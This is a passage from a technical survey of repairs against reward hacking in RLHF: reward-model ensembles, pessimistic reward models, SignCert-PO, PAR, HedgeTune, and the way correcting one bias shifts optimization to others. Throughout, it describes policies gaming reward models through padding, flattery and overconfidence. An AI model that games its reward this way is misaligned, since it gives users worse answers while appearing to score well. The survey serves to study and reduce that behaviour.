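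Miao and colleagues' information-theoretic reward modelling, InfoRM, has a similar aim. It compresses each response into a smaller representation and is penalized for keeping information that doesn't help predict annotators' choices. Hacked responses tend to be outliers in this representation, which gives developers a way to detect them. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, InfoRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 71.2% after training on 40,000 comparisons. But the language model's average benchmark score was about 0.1 points lower after PPO with InfoRM than before it.

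Both methods discard details that don't help predict the labels. If annotators often choose longer answers, length helps predict the labels, so there is no clear reason to expect either method to discard it.

### Combining several reward models

Banerjee and Gopalan found that reward models trained on the same labels can disagree by a couple of points about a single response. An ensemble uses that disagreement to identify unreliable scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared two cautious ways of combining scores: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

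Suppose three reward models score response A at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and response B at 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. B has the higher average, 1.1 compared with 1.0, but only because one model rates it highly. Two other rules for combining the scores choose A. Taking the lowest score gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives A almost 1.0 and B about 0.2.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had, but also ran experiments with 25% label noise. With and without the noise, the cautious rules nearly eliminated overoptimization under best-of-N. Under PPO they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The repair also worked without label noise, so its success doesn't show that noise was the main cause. Ensembles reduce any error that varies between reward models, including errors from chance differences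 in training.

Ensembles of reward models can't reduce errors that all their members share, such as a preference for flattery, because the members then agree and the ensemble doesn't lower the score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every member. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because their errors were less alike. But even separately pretrained members learned from the same human comparisons, so they could still share errors that came from that data.

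### Lowering scores that the data do not support

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, deliberately search for overrated responses. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly uses it to pick the best of 64 responses. It then adjusts the reward model to minimize

average score of the picks − average score of reference responses + w · prediction loss

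The prediction loss measures how badly the reward model predicts the annotators' choices, and w is its weight, set to 10. If a response scores highly only because the reward model extrapolated badly, PET can lower its score without increasing this loss. If the comparisons support the high score, lowering it increases the loss. PET therefore targets generalization error, and a preference that annotators consistently showed, such as one for longer answers, would largely survive.

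Xu and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often another language model rated these summaries above human-written ones, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

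Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries and the pessimistic one did not. This is strong evidence that the poor summaries came from responses the ordinary model overrated. It also shows that a policy can move far from the reference policy without getting worse. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well as the pessimistic one without it, so on this task PET mainly replaced the penalty.

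The gain was larger in an experiment where PPO trained the model to continue film reviews positively and a classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final score. PET scored 98.3 on average, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The labels contained no human bias, which made the task easier for a method that corrects only generalization error.

PET also improved best-of-N. With 16 samples, the summaries it picked beat human summaries 38.2% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary reward model. With 128 samples, the rates were 36.8% and 34.2%. The ordinary reward model's win rate was generally still rising with more samples, so overoptimization had not clearly begun, and preventing it probably does not explain PET's advantage.

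Xu and colleagues prove that PET's best-of-N policy does nearly as well as any other best-of-N policy whose responses the data cover adequately. The possible shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that one of the candidate reward models is exactly right. It therefore allows for random disagreement between annotators, but not systematic mistakes.

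### Giving less weight to uncertain updates

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking often begins when the reward model gets the sign of a response's advantage wrong, so that training makes a bad response more likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, leaves the reward model unchanged and gives less weight to responses whose advantage could easily change sign.

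A response's advantage depends on how its internal representation, h, differs from the average representation of all the responses to the same prompt. The smallest change to the last layer's weights that could flip the sign is

Δ = size of the advantage / distance between h and the average representation

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.4, but one is at a distance of 1 from the average and the other at a distance of 8. Their values of Δ are 0.4 and 0.05. With ε at 0.02, the first keeps 95% of its advantage and the second only 60%. If Δ is smaller than ε, the multiplier is negative, and training pushes the response in the opposite direction.

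Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization and general instructions, using a gold reward model to judge the results. The method reduced reward hacking, and in most settings it had a higher win rate than the alternatives, including an ensemble that penalized disagreement. This supports their assumption, but it doesn't show that wrong signs are the main cause of reward hacking, since smaller weights also make the updates more conservative in general.

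SignCert-PO detects fragile scores, which are not always the wrong ones. If a reward model has learned to strongly favor padding, a padded answer can have a large advantage and a large Δ, and the method would then treat a systematic error as a reliable signal.

### Capping extreme scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model's ranking alone and limit how much the policy can gain from very high scores. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with

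σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response would be preferred to the reference response. It levels off as the lead grows, so raising the lead from five to ten points adds less than 0.007.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, after removing noisy examples from the data. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each policy to the model before PPO, after adjusting for length. WARM is a kind of ensemble that averages the weights of several reward models. ODIN (2024) trains one score that correlates with length and another that doesn't, then uses only the second.

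| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Score clipped around the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

With the ordinary score, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. Fu and colleagues had removed noisy examples, so cleaning the data was not enough to prevent it. Clipping the score around its running average also failed, perhaps because the limits rise with the policy's scores.

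PAR may have succeeded partly because it weakens optimization, not only because it limits extreme scores. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so PAR makes every difference between scores at least four times smaller. If the KL coefficient stays the same, this weakens optimization at least as much as raising that coefficient fourfold. Fu and colleagues found that rescaling the scores worked nearly as well as PAR, and that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking with the ordinary score.

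PAR may also help by making training more stable. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict future reward, and large rewards make that harder. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, so Fu and colleagues conclude that a more stable critic accounts for an important part of the benefit.

PAR doesn't change how answers are ranked, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. If a flattering answer scores above an honest one, it still does after the transformation, although by a smaller margin. PAR also has no effect on best-of-N, which uses only the ranking.

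### Limiting best-of-N

With best-of-N, the simplest protection is to use a smaller N. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this kind of caution "hedging", as in hedging a bet, which is unrelated to hedging in the sense of expressing doubt in an answer. They show that for a broad class of selection methods, once the true reward starts to fall as selection becomes stricter, it does not recover. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the setting where the true reward peaks, such as the best value of N.

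In the example based on the curves from Gao and colleagues, the gold reward peaked at about 150 samples per prompt. Stopping there would avoid the later decline, but the reward model would still make the same mistakes. Finding the peak also requires some measure of the true reward. If developers use a judge that shares the reward model's biases, they may choose too many samples per prompt.

### When one bias replaces another

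The agreement penalty and the removal of bias directions, both described earlier, each target one systematic error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure to another, such as length, confidence or sycophancy.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a plain, a padded, an overconfident or a flattering answer. The plain answer is best, but the reward model scores the padded one 0.5 points higher, the overconfident one 0.4 higher and the flattering one 0.3 higher. The table shows the optimal policy with beta at 0.1, before and after developers remove the bonus for padding.

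| Answer | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Padded | 66.2% | 1.3% |
| Overconfident | 24.4% | 71.2% |
| Flattering | 9.0% | 26.2% |

The repair nearly eliminates padding, so it would look like a success if developers measured only length. But almost 99% of answers are still bad, and overconfidence and flattery are about three times as common as before. To test a repair properly, developers therefore need to train a policy against the corrected reward and measure several biases, including those the repair didn't target. They should also test more than one strength of optimization, since a small remaining bias may matter only when beta is low.

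Repairing a reward can even worsen the behaviour the repair targets. In a comparison by Fu and colleagues, the policy trained with ODIN wrote the longest answers, although ODIN's score was designed not to reward length. The policy may have exploited some other error in the reward that happened to produce long text.

### Results by repair

| Repair | Error targeted | Failure measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
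| CleanRM | Label errors that vary between examples | Unsafe answers | Fewer after 20 updates; no test of overoptimization or needless refusal |
| BNRM | Label noise and superficial features | Length bias; overoptimization under best-of-N | Weaker correlation with length and higher gold reward; no policy test with noisy labels |
| InfoRM, as tested by Duan and colleagues | Superficial features | Benchmark scores after PPO | Almost no change |
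| Ensembles | Errors that differ between reward models | Overoptimization | Much less, with or without label noise; shared errors remain |
| PET | Overrated responses that the data do not support | Poor summaries without a KL penalty | Win rate of 40.8% instead of 7.2%; an ordinary reward with a KL penalty reached 40.2% |
| SignCert-PO | Advantages whose sign could easily flip | Reward hacking against a gold model | Less hacking, and the best win rate in most settings |
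| PAR | Extreme scores | Collapse in quality under PPO | Win rate of 70.8% instead of 0.1%; smaller benefit with GRPO |
| HedgeTune | Too strict a selection of high scores | Overoptimization under best-of-N | Less decline in true reward; ranking errors remain |
| ODIN, as tested by Fu and colleagues | Length bias | Quality and length after PPO | Win rate of 0%, with longer answers |
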